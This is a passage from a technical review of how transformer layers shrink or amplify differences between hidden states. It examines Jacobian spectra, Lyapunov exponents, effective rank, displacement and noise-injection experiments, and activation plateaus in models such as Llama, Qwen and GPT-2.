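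In the nearest existing test, Rana removed the unembedding directions for the 62 answer names. This left the directions for thousands of other tokens in place, including related words such as "Argentine", so the grouping that remained could still lie entirely in directions that affect the scores.

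## Derivatives: do layers shrink small differences?

The output layer can force the final states of different prompts together, but a layer's effect on a small change in one prompt's state depends on that layer's Jacobian, $J_l$. If two hidden states differ by a tiny offset $\delta$ when they enter layer $l$, they differ by $J_l\delta$ when they leave it. Attractor-like late layers would shorten most such offsets. Several groups that have measured Jacobians in language models disagree about whether this happens.

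### Singular values and eigenvalues

How much a layer stretches a small difference between hidden states depends on the direction of the difference. The layer's matrix of derivatives, $J$, maps a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and the stretching factors along them are its singular values. The layer shrinks every small difference only if the largest singular value is below 1. For a difference in a random direction, the average squared stretching factor is $\|J\|_F^2/d$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

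An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates offsets while stretching or shrinking them. Eigenvalues determine the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. If all of them have absolute values below 1, every offset eventually shrinks toward zero.

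For a normal matrix, one with perpendicular eigenvectors, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can amplify an offset for a long time even though all its eigenvalues are below 1. For example, both eigenvalues of

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 1\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

are 0.9, but its singular values are 1.53 and 0.53. If $A$ acts repeatedly on the offset (0, 1), the offset grows to a length of 3.9 after nine or ten steps. After 32 steps, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, its length is still 1.2, and it only falls below 1 at step 35. A network with such layers would end before the contraction showed.

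### What a pre-norm block can shrink

Llama and Qwen models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a state by its root-mean-square size $S=|h|/\sqrt d$ without subtracting the mean. Jaca and colleagues write its Jacobian as $P_\perp/S$, where $P_\perp$ removes the part of an offset that points along $h$. If $B$ is the Jacobian of an attention or MLP block with respect to its normalised input (including the learned scale), the residual update has the Jacobian

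$$J = I + \frac{1}{S}\,B\,P_\perp .$$

An offset along $h$ keeps exactly the same length through a pre-norm block, because the normalisation removes it before the block computes its update. So no single pre-norm block can shrink every small raw difference.

Because of the factor $1/S$, a block has less influence on small differences when the state is long. If $B$ triples a change, the block adds three times the offset when $S$ is 1 but a tenth of it when $S$ is 30. *Mix-LN* (2024) points out that the derivative approaches the identity matrix as outputs accumulate and states lengthen. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* derives that its eigenvalues are already close to 1 in the late layers of untrained pre-norm transformers. Such a layer leaves small raw differences almost unchanged.

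To shrink an offset, a block has to respond against it. With $R=J-I$ for the block's response,

$$|J\delta|^2=|\delta|^2+|R\delta|^2+2\,\delta\cdot R\delta .$$

A response half as long as the offset makes the offset 1.12 times as long if the two are at right angles, and halves it if they point in opposite directions. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so a block whose responses are unrelated to the offset lengthens it slightly. A block shrinks the offset only if it has learned to produce responses that point against it.

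Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. This would shrink differences between hidden states if a layer cancelled more when the previous layer had written more, but not if it only removed a vector common to all states.

### Growth over several layers

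The Jacobian of several layers is the product of their Jacobians. The finite-depth Lyapunov exponent expresses the resulting growth as an average rate per layer:

$$\lambda=\frac1T\,\ln\frac{|J_{l+T-1}\cdots J_l\,\delta|}{|\delta|}.$$

The value is positive if the offset has grown over the $T$ layers and negative if it has shrunk. The standard Lyapunov exponent is the limit as $T$ goes to infinity, so it isn't defined for a network of fixed depth. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the finite version to interpret a transformer Jacobian averaged over tokens.

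*Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Akashi and colleagues, 2024) reports the exponent for the direction in which differences grow fastest. In a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into three classes, the first three layers mostly expanded differences and the later ones contracted them. But in BERT-mini, a language model with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, every layer expanded differences on film reviews, and more strongly than before training. BERT normalises its states after each addition, which keeps them from steadily lengthening, so norm growth cannot explain this expansion. However, because the exponent measures only the fastest-growing direction, it can be positive even if differences shrink in all the others.

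Even if every layer can stretch some differences, the network as a whole may also shrink all of them. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), a study of a model that receives its own output as input, notes that the largest exponent can't exceed the average logarithm of the largest stretching factor at each step. This is only an upper bound, so those factors can exceed 1 without any lasting growth. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of an offset and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 2, but together they shrink every offset to a fifth. This can happen even with a residual connection, because other terms in the product can cancel the contribution of the identity, as *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out.

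### Growth in angle

Jacobians describe raw distance. For a small offset, the angular distance between $h$ and $h+\delta$ is $|P_\perp\delta|/|h|$, because only the part of the offset at right angles to $h$ changes its direction. After the layer, the state is $h'$, the offset is $J\delta$, and $P'_\perp$ removes the part along $h'$. The angular distance has therefore changed by the factor

$$\frac{\text{angle after}}{\text{angle before}}=\frac{|P'_\perp J\delta|\,/\,|P_\perp\delta|}{|h'|\,/\,|h|}.$$

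The numerator is the raw growth at right angles to the state, and the denominator is the norm growth. Suppose the raw growth is a factor of 1.05 per layer and the norm growth is a factor of 1.10. After ten layers, the offset is $1.05^{10}=1.63$ times as long and the state is $1.10^{10}=2.59$ times as long, so the angle has shrunk to 0.63 of its original value. The Lyapunov exponent is $+0.049$ per layer for raw distance and $-0.047$ per layer for angle.

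A layer that leaves an offset unchanged can still shrink its angle if the state's norm grows. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng et al., 2025) reports that in a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the norm grew by a factor of 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. If an offset at right angles to the state kept the same length over the second stretch, its angle would shrink to about an eighth of its initial value.

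### Jacobians of three full-size models

The most complete measurements are in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), by the same two researchers who wrote *Transformer Dynamics*. They computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 text samples from Wikipedia. For OLMo, they repeated this at the start of training, as an untrained baseline, and after 471,000 and 1.41 million steps.

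They call an eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1 an expanding mode. In Llama, they divide the layers into three groups:

| Layers | Largest singular value divided by smallest | Expanding modes | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 1,000,000 | more than in the middle | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 100 to 1,000 | 17–30% | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | more than in the middle | 0.56 |

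Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the output directions it turns them into. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions.

On this evidence, the middle layers come closest to contracting, and the late layers expand again. The other two models show a similar pattern. The percentages are less certain because Fernando and Guitchounts elsewhere give a range of 33 to 61 percent for expanding modes without naming the model.

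The late layers also shrink some directions very strongly. In the trained models, the largest singular value changes little from the middle layers to the late ones, but the smallest drops sharply, so the ratio in the table rises again. The ratio doesn't show how many directions shrink, because a single direction out of 4,096 shrunk almost to zero would be enough to produce it.

A low share of expanding modes need not mean contraction either, since the matrix $A$ above has none and still stretches. The size of this effect can be estimated from a measure called the Henrici departure, written here as $\eta$, which is 0 for a normal matrix and close to 1 for a strongly non-normal one. By its definition,

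$$\frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d}=\frac{\text{mean of } |\lambda_i|^2}{1-\eta^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. In Llama, $\eta$ falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. At 0.91, the typical (root-mean-square) stretching of a random offset is 2.4 times what the eigenvalues alone suggest, and at 0.47 it is 1.13 times. Eigenvalues are therefore a reasonable guide in the late layers but a poor one in the early layers. For a random offset to shrink on average in a late layer, the typical absolute eigenvalue has to be below about 0.88.

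The rising symmetry comes from the residual connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the self-alignment of the remainder $R$ stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The size of $R$ relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The late layers of a trained Llama therefore come closer to passing small differences on unchanged, but their blocks still alter them considerably. In the untrained OLMo, nearly all eigenvalues were close to 1, as the theory for untrained pre-norm networks predicts.

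About 98 percent of the eigenvalues in all three models were complex, and the two researchers conclude that information moves through rotating modes at every depth. This figure is weak evidence of anything learned, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which makes almost 99 percent of its eigenvalues complex.

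### Few directions but not short distances

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers to find how a change at the first layer affects the final state. They summarised the product by its effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. If $k$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. It was 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. They kept only the 512 largest singular values when composing layers, which limits any result to 512, so the untrained value is probably too low and the real drop larger.

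They describe this as only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions surviving to the end. But a low effective rank doesn't mean that the other directions disappear or that distances shrink. Multiplying a matrix by 1,000 leaves its effective rank the same. A map that stretches one direction 100-fold and nine others twofold has an effective rank of 1.03, although it makes every offset at least twice as long. A map that shrinks offsets in all 4,096 directions to a tenth of their length has an effective rank of 4,096. A map of rank one erases every direction except one, but it can stretch that one by any amount.

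Effective rank measures funnelling, in which small changes that start out pointing in different directions end up nearly parallel because a few directions grow much more than the rest. The states near a given trajectory would then spread along a thin sheet, whereas a point attractor would gather them in one place.

A further experiment suggests that the funnel comes from amplification, with a few directions dominating because the layers stretch them so strongly. Any square matrix can be written as its eigenvalues plus a non-normal part in a suitable basis (the Schur form). Removing the non-normal part from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random matrices of the same size raised the rank to 216. As the non-normal part was restored, the size of the whole product grew by several orders of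 magnitude.

The funnel is not mainly a late-layer effect. The effective rank falls most steeply when the product is extended to include the early layers.

### Isolated tokens and average Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians, but they ran each layer on the last token's state alone, without the rest of the prompt. The token could then attend only to itself, so its attention weight was always 1. If that weight were 0.05 in the full prompt, the isolated layer would overstate the effect of a change passing through the token's attention to itself 20-fold. The attention output also differs from that in the real run, so the MLP block receives a state that never occurs there.

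Isolation also removes the effect of changing attention weights. A change in a token's state can alter which tokens it attends to, but a lone token can attend only to itself. Jaca and colleagues split the derivative of attention into a part with fixed attention weights and a part that comes from changes in the weights. The fixed part mixes changes from different tokens and can't amplify them beyond what the block's weight matrices allow. In their analysis, all amplification that depends on the current state comes from the second part, which isolation removes.

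Averaging can also make a layer seem to shrink differences more than it does. The singular values in the table come from individual samples, but the eigenvalues come from one Jacobian per layer, averaged over all 1,000 samples. Suppose a layer rotates offsets by 90 degrees for half the samples and by −90 degrees for the other half. It preserves every length, but the average of the two rotations is the zero matrix, with all eigenvalues equal to 0. More generally, the mean of $\|J\|_F^2$ over samples is never smaller than $\|J\|_F^2$ for the averaged matrix, so averaging can only make the typical stretching look weaker. If the Jacobians of middle layers vary more between texts than those of other layers, some of the apparent contraction there could come from averaging.

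### Do layers reinforce each other?

If each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer stretched, small differences grow exponentially. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for this in more than 30 language models. They computed each layer's Jacobian without the residual connection and compared the directions it stretches most with those of other layers. These directions were coupled across depth in trained models but not in untrained ones. The coupling was stronger in models that scored higher on benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.80.

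In the ideal case that they analyse, all layers share the same singular directions, the output directions equal the input directions, and the singular values $s_j$ do not change with depth. After $l$ layers, the part of an offset along direction $j$ has then grown by the factor

$$(1+s_j)^l .$$

Singular values can't be negative, so this model never shrinks a raw difference, but it can shrink angles. If the state lengthens by a factor of 1.10 per layer and an offset at right angles to it has $s_j=0.05$, we get the worked example of raw expansion with angular contraction.

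Aubry and colleagues also use the formula to explain why the states themselves lengthen exponentially. This explanation is less convincing because a block's derivative along the state is zero, so it gives little information about how the state grows. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that multiplying a model's ordinary Jacobian by its input does not reproduce its output.

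Golden therefore computed a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the normalisation factors, attention weights and parts of the activation functions as constants. It reproduces the output almost perfectly, but only at the exact input. It also has very low rank, which Fernando and Guitchounts cite in support of their own funnel. But with the normalisation factor held constant, doubling the input of a normalisation would double its output, when the output actually stays the same. The low rank is therefore not evidence about whether layers shrink small differences.

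The coupling result seems to conflict with another finding by Fernando and Guitchounts. They compared the directions each layer writes most strongly with those the next layer amplifies most. In Llama the overlap was at chance level, 0.016. In trained OLMo it was 0.032, and 0.060 without the residual connection.

The two studies compare different directions. Suppose every layer reads the first coordinate of an offset and adds a tenth of it to the second. All layers then have the same input direction and the same output direction, which counts as perfect coupling. But no layer reads what the previous one wrote, so the overlap between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction is zero. After 32 layers, the offset (1, 0) becomes (1, 3.2), which is 3.4 times as long. If each layer instead added the tenth back to the first coordinate, the offset would grow 21-fold.

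Both studies use raw derivatives, so the distinction between raw and angular distance doesn't explain their disagreement. Coupling can exist without the exponential growth expected in the ideal case. The assumption that output directions equal input directions also looks wrong for Llama, where the self-alignment without the residual connection never exceeded about 0.20. However, the comparison isn't conclusive, because Aubry and colleagues kept the full prompt while the other study used isolated tokens.

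### The disagreement about late layers

Li and colleagues report that small differences diverge in deeper layers and converge in shallow ones. Their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" has the same form as the finite-depth exponent above. To measure it at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, they changed one of the 5,120 coordinates of one token's state by 0.01, or by 1 percent of its value, and ran the next layer. They then divided the change in each output coordinate by the original change and called the coordinate divergent if the ratio exceeded 1. They illustrated the result with the prompt "Cats are animals".

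This procedure can mistake growth for convergence. If a nudge of 0.01 changes all 5,120 coordinates of the next state by 0.005, every coordinate counts as convergent, even though the offset has become 36 times as long. The procedure can't mistake convergence for growth, because if any single coordinate changes by more than the nudge, the whole offset has grown. So the divergence in deep layers is better supported than the convergence in shallow ones, at least for the nudges tested.

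Rounding could still produce false divergence if the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic. Hidden-state entries grow with depth, and in the usual 16-bit format, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.06 apart, which is more than the nudge of 0.01. Jaca and colleagues found in their own 16-bit experiments that rounding errors hid the smallest perturbations.

Li and colleagues also cite a drop of more than 20 percent in multiple-choice accuracy when they set the smallest 5 percent of each layer's outputs to zero. This shows that the model is fragile, but because they disturbed every layer, it doesn't measure whether a difference grows from one layer to the next. They speculate that shallow layers approach fixed-point attractors and deeper ones strange attractors, which are typical of chaotic systems. That is nearly the reverse of the idea that late layers settle into stable states.

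Jaca and colleagues (July 2026) measured each component separately in a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini. The MLP blocks stretched random changes on average in all but the first few layers, and the stretching increased toward the output. Attention's largest singular value was also above 1 in every layer. But these figures describe changes to a block's input after normalisation. The effect on the residual stream is smaller by the factor $S$, which grows with depth, so stronger MLP stretching in late layers need not mean that the original offset grows faster.

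They then tested whole layers by adding small perturbations to a token's embedding and following them through the network. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same length through the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. This is the only result in these studies where small raw differences shrink late in a language model. It fits the proposal by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark that the last layers remove features no longer needed for the prediction.

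This curve and the results of Fernando and Guitchounts are closer to opposites on contraction, although Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between them. Expanding modes are rarest in the middle layers, where the perturbations keep their length, and become more common in the late layers, where the perturbations shrink.

The difference between raw and angular distance does not explain the disagreement either, because all three studies measured raw changes. A more likely explanation is that they tested different directions. Eigenvalue counts give every mode the same weight, and Li and colleagues perturbed single coordinates. But earlier layers turn a perturbation at the embedding toward a few directions before it reaches the late layers. Suppose a late layer halves the first of 100 coordinates and stretches the other 99 by a factor of 1.2. Then 99 percent of its modes expand, and a perturbation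 to any one of those 99 coordinates grows. But if the earlier layers have turned all perturbations toward the first coordinate, they all shrink in this layer.

Converting the results to angles could change their implications. The expansion that Li and colleagues reported would be angular only if the part of the offset perpendicular to the state grew faster than the state's norm, which grew by a factor of about 1.08 per layer. The late shrinking in the smaller Qwen model could weaken or disappear. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the state became shorter in the final layer, where the attention output pointed against the final state. If offsets shrink to 0.9 of their length while the state shrinks to 0.8 of its length, the angle between the two states grows by 12.5 percent.

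A direct test would use one model with the full prompt in place. It would apply equally small offsets at the embedding, in random directions and in single coordinates at the first late layer, and record the raw length and the angle after each later layer. Jaca and colleagues found that the size of a perturbation in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with an exponent of 0.993, so Jacobians should describe offsets this small well. They may not describe larger offsets well, especially where a slightly larger offset crosses the edge of an activation plateau and the MLP blocks respond much more strongly.

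## Experiments that displace a hidden state

Derivatives describe what happens to an infinitesimal offset. An experimenter can test a larger one by replacing a hidden state with a displaced version, running the remaining layers, and measuring how far the result is from an undisturbed run of the same prompt.

Many experiments compare only the model's outputs, usually by computing the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the displacement. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A small divergence shows that the output is insensitive to the displacement, but not that the hidden state has returned to its undisplaced value.

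### Recovery and insensitivity

Suppose an experimenter pushes a state of length 50 sideways by 10, and the state grows to a length of 400 by the late layers. Three quite different outcomes could leave the prediction almost unchanged:

| What the layers do with the push | Raw distance between the runs | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel most of it | 10 → 1 | 0.2 → 0.0025 |
| Leave it alone | 10 → 10 | 0.2 → 0.025 |
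| Make it four times as long | 10 → 40 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

The state returns to its path only in the top row. In the middle row, the blocks do not respond to the push, which becomes small relative to the state as the state's norm grows. In the bottom row, the layers amplify the push, but the state's norm grows by a larger factor. The angle falls in all three cases, so only the raw distance distinguishes them.

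The depth of the displacement also matters, because a later one has fewer layers left to correct it. Suppose every layer of a 32-layer model shrinks a displacement by 10 percent. A displacement at layer 7 then passes through about 25 layers and ends at 7 percent of its original length. One at layer 23 passes through about nine and ends at 39 percent, and one just before the last layer ends at 90 percent. An experimenter who compared only these final lengths would conclude that late layers correct displacements least, even though every layer shrinks them by the same proportion. A fair comparison measures each displacement after the same number of further layers.

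### Moving a state around a plane

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B recover after being displaced. They recorded the last token's state before every attention block and every MLP block, 64 states per text, for 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They pooled these states, computed the first two principal components (the directions in which the states vary most), and laid a grid of typically 10 by 10 points over the plane those components span. They then ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", moved the state to each grid point at a chosen layer, and followed its path through the plane.

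States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Their paths varied less and stayed closer to the undisturbed path, as measured by mean squared error. After a displacement at layer 0, the paths varied widely and often ended far from the undisturbed one. Displacement at layer 31 disrupted them even more. The two researchers suggest that the model has "stable computational channels" that keep states on course, and they place the attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers.

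Their results don't fit that location well, because layer 0 gave poor recovery, and layer 23 is more than two thirds of the way through the model. The layer 31 result is weak evidence of how late layers respond to a displacement, because at most two layers remained to correct it.

A bigger problem is how they built the displaced states. Each one has the form

$$h' = \mu + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two principal components, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the coordinates of the grid point, and $\mu$ is the mean of all recorded states. In the other 4,094 directions, the state takes its average value over all texts and all depths. So even a grid point that lies exactly on the undisturbed path gives a state without most of what the model had computed about the prompt. Since states lengthen with depth, the pooled mean also reflects mainly late layers, and a state rebuilt for layer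 7 may be much longer than any that normally occurs there. Rebuilding the original state from its own two coordinates, without moving it, would have shown how much of the disruption comes from the rebuilding.

The same loss makes the recovery hard to interpret. If the experimenters replaced only the last token's state, later attention blocks could still read the earlier tokens and restore the missing information, so the path might return even if no layer cancelled the displacement. The path could also return in the plane while the state stayed far away in other directions.

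A test on a single prompt cannot show whether the state returns to that prompt's path or to a path that all prompts share. Fernando and Guitchounts expected a return to the mean trajectory. If most texts follow nearly the same curve in this plane, a state could rejoin the curve without recovering anything specific to its prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but show no data, and they acknowledge that such large jumps may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes. They propose adding noise or swapping in states from other texts instead.

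### Noise and injected vectors

*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026), a study related to weight pruning, added random noise vectors to hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the relative drift, which is the gap between the runs with and without noise as a fraction of the state's length. Noise of 1 percent grew when added in an early layer, but shrank steadily with depth when added in a middle or late one. Noise of 0.01 percent grew with depth when added in any of the layers tested, including layer 24.

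Norm growth alone could explain the shrinking, but not why the result depends on the size of the noise, because the undisturbed run is the same in both cases. The study attributes the perturbation's growth at 0.01 percent noise to the layers' Jacobians, which can stretch small differences, and treats absorption as an effect of larger perturbations.

Both results would also follow if the drift tended toward some common level between 0.01 and 1 percent. This can happen in chaotic systems, where nearby states separate while distant ones return to the same region. Rounding error can produce the same pattern if the model runs in 16-bit arithmetic, where noise of 0.01 percent is smaller than the rounding steps. The experiment would need 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish chaos from rounding error.

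*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) studied whether models can report on vectors injected into their hidden states. After injection, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned toward 1, and the part of the disturbance along the injected direction decayed exponentially with depth. The study calls this strong evidence of recovery, but the rising cosine is weak evidence because a growing vector shared by both states would also produce it.

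The decay along the injected direction is more informative, but it can also occur when a layer rotates the disturbance without shrinking it. If a layer turns the offset (1, 0) into (0.1, 0.99), the component along the injected direction falls by 90 percent while the offset's length hardly changes. Showing that the layers had removed the disturbance would require measuring the length of the whole offset.

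*Detecting the Disturbance* also uses the decay to explain why vectors injected late, for instance at layer 20, fail to affect the output. But attenuation alone should weaken early injections more than late ones, because early injections pass through more of the attenuating layers. The study's other explanation, that too few layers remain to process a late injection, is better.

For small displacements, the clearest measurement of raw length comes from Jaca and colleagues, who perturbed the embedding of a small Qwen model and found that the perturbations shrank in the last layers. None of these noise and injection experiments shows a large displacement shrinking in raw length across the late layers.

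### The plateau test

Another kind of experiment varies the size of the displacement to find when the output begins to change. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gave GPT-2 Small ten-token texts and rotated the last token's state toward a random direction just before the second layer, keeping the state's length constant. They measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence. They did the same with artificial states drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

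With a real starting state, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas with an artificial one it began to change as soon as the rotation began. Heimersheim and Mendel called the flat region around a real state an activation plateau. The plateau is surprisingly wide, since a rotation of 40 degrees moves a state by 68 percent of its length.

Some flatness is inevitable because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the output. But this also applies to artificial states, so it does not explain the contrast. The contrast also appeared in the raw distance between late hidden states, not only in the predictions.

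However, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, displaced states in the middle of the model and found that the raw distance after the last layer grew in proportion to small displacements rather than staying flat, averaged over about 2 million tokens. If the slope of that line is below 1, the layers shrink the displacement. A slope of 1 means they preserve its length, and a higher slope means they amplify it. An activation plateau is compatible with all three, because it only requires the slope to be lower near a real state than farther away.

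A plot's scale can make a lasting displacement look like recovery. The figures from Adler and colleagues imply that the average states of two typical tokens end up about 160 apart in GPT-2. A displacement of 20 that persisted in full would look small on a plot with that range.

*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, plateaus between two real states become sharper with each additional layer between the displacement and the measurement. Late layers contributed to this sharpening, but less than the same number of earlier layers.

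### Error correction as an explanation

Heimersheim and Mendel ran the test because of the theory of superposition. In this theory, each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and a network has many more features than that space has dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so every active feature produces small false signals along many others. If layers compute with these signals and pass the errors on, the errors accumulate. Such a network needs error correction, which suppresses weak signals and keeps strong ones.

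Such a mechanism could produce a plateau. Suppose GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, has 20,000 features, and an inactive feature affects its blocks only if the feature's signal is at least 5. A random displacement of length 20 typically adds a signal of $20/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.7, to each feature. The largest of these 20,000 false signals is about 3, so none of them affects the blocks. A displacement of the same length along a single feature's direction adds 20 to that feature's signal and has a strong effect.

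But a false signal that the blocks don't respond to stays in the residual stream, so the displacement keeps its length of 20. Error correction by thresholds is therefore enough to make the output insensitive to the displacement, and it would give the slope of 1 described above. The state returns to its path only if the blocks also cancel the error.

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, Lawrence Chan, who had co-written a theoretical paper on computing in superposition, argued that superposition isn't needed to explain the results. His first premise is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text. Many small changes to a prompt should not change the answer, so the output can't vary much between the slightly different states these changes produce. For instance, a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly should give the same answer if the prompt contains different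 worked examples. Artificial states don't have to meet this requirement, so their outputs can change as soon as the states are displaced. His second premise is that the model reads information along particular directions. Almost any random displacement is nearly at right angles to these, so it has little effect.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not distinguish networks with superposition from networks without it, but replied that correct behaviour does not explain *how* a model stays insensitive to the displacement. The displacement might reach the end of the network intact, where the final normalisation, unembedding or softmax hides it. To check this, the researchers displaced states at the last layer, the twelfth, instead of the second, and the difference between real and artificial states disappeared. Heimersheim concluded that the layers in between must limit the disturbance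 when the starting state is real, and that some form of error correction is still needed to explain this.

The two positions are compatible, because Chan gives a reason for training to produce plateaus and Heimersheim asks for the mechanism. Chan's second premise can't supply that mechanism. If the model read its features linearly, doubling a displacement would double its effect, with no flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The premise also can't explain the difference between real and artificial starting states, because a random displacement is nearly at right angles to the reading directions in both cases. That difference must therefore come from the first premise, together with some nonlinearity that creates the flat stretch.

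The last-layer check matters more to the attractor hypothesis than the dispute about superposition does. It shows that the final layer and the output stage cannot create a plateau on their own, but not which of the other layers create it, or whether those layers cancel the displacement or just don't amplify it.

The plateau also seems to require a state that closely resembles a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial states from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into a small number of directions. These states did not have plateaus like those around real states. Either the tool's directions are not the ones GPT-2 uses, or a plausible list of features is not enough to put a state on a plateau.

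### Do layers correct some directions more than others?

Error correction should suppress random noise but not real features. Heimersheim and Mendel first tested this prediction by comparing displacements toward another real state with displacements toward an artificial one. It took a smaller displacement toward the real state to change the output. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the test was flawed because both kinds of displacement partly subtracted the original state, which has a strong effect of its own. When they used differences between two unrelated states instead, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note expressing less confidence in the earlier result.

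*Finding features in transformers* (2026) revisited the question using directions for known concepts, such as the average difference in hidden state between English prompts and their Mandarin translations. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, displacements along these directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random displacements did. In Qwen3, a rotation of about 20 degrees toward Mandarin made around 80 percent of the output tokens Mandarin.

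A strong response to a concept direction does not by itself show error correction, because even a linear network responds more strongly in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compared pairs of concept directions with mixtures of the two directions in each pair. They displaced states at layer 2 and measured the raw distance at the second-to-last layer between runs with and without the displacement. The 33 concepts included gender, wealth, tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. For each direction, they found the smallest rotation at which the median response over 30 short texts crossed a threshold.

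Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the parts of a displacement along two directions, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances at which each direction alone breaks through the plateau. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with

$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p=1.$$

For $p=2$ this is an ellipse. If both directions break through at the same distance $r$, an even mixture of them does too. For larger $p$ the edge bulges outward, and the even mixture breaks through at the greater distance $2^{1/2-1/p}r$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the edge becomes a square, and a mixture breaks through only when one of its components reaches the threshold for its own direction.

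The table below gives the exponents for Gemma 2 9B. One of the methods, MELBO, searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples.

| Kind of direction | Median exponent | Mean exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
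| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

Concept directions also gave exponents above 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. As the researchers rotated the concept directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

An exponent above 2 suggests selective correction because a mixture of directions then has less effect than its parts. An exponent of 2 can't produce this difference for enough directions, because the response then depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the state has dimensions. Superposition requires the network to favour many more features than that.

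The effect is small, though. At an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture must go only 4.6 percent farther than a pure direction, compared with 41 percent for fully separate thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their concept directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the exact ones was about 0.8. This supports their argument, although they give little weight to the exact numbers because the network is so different.

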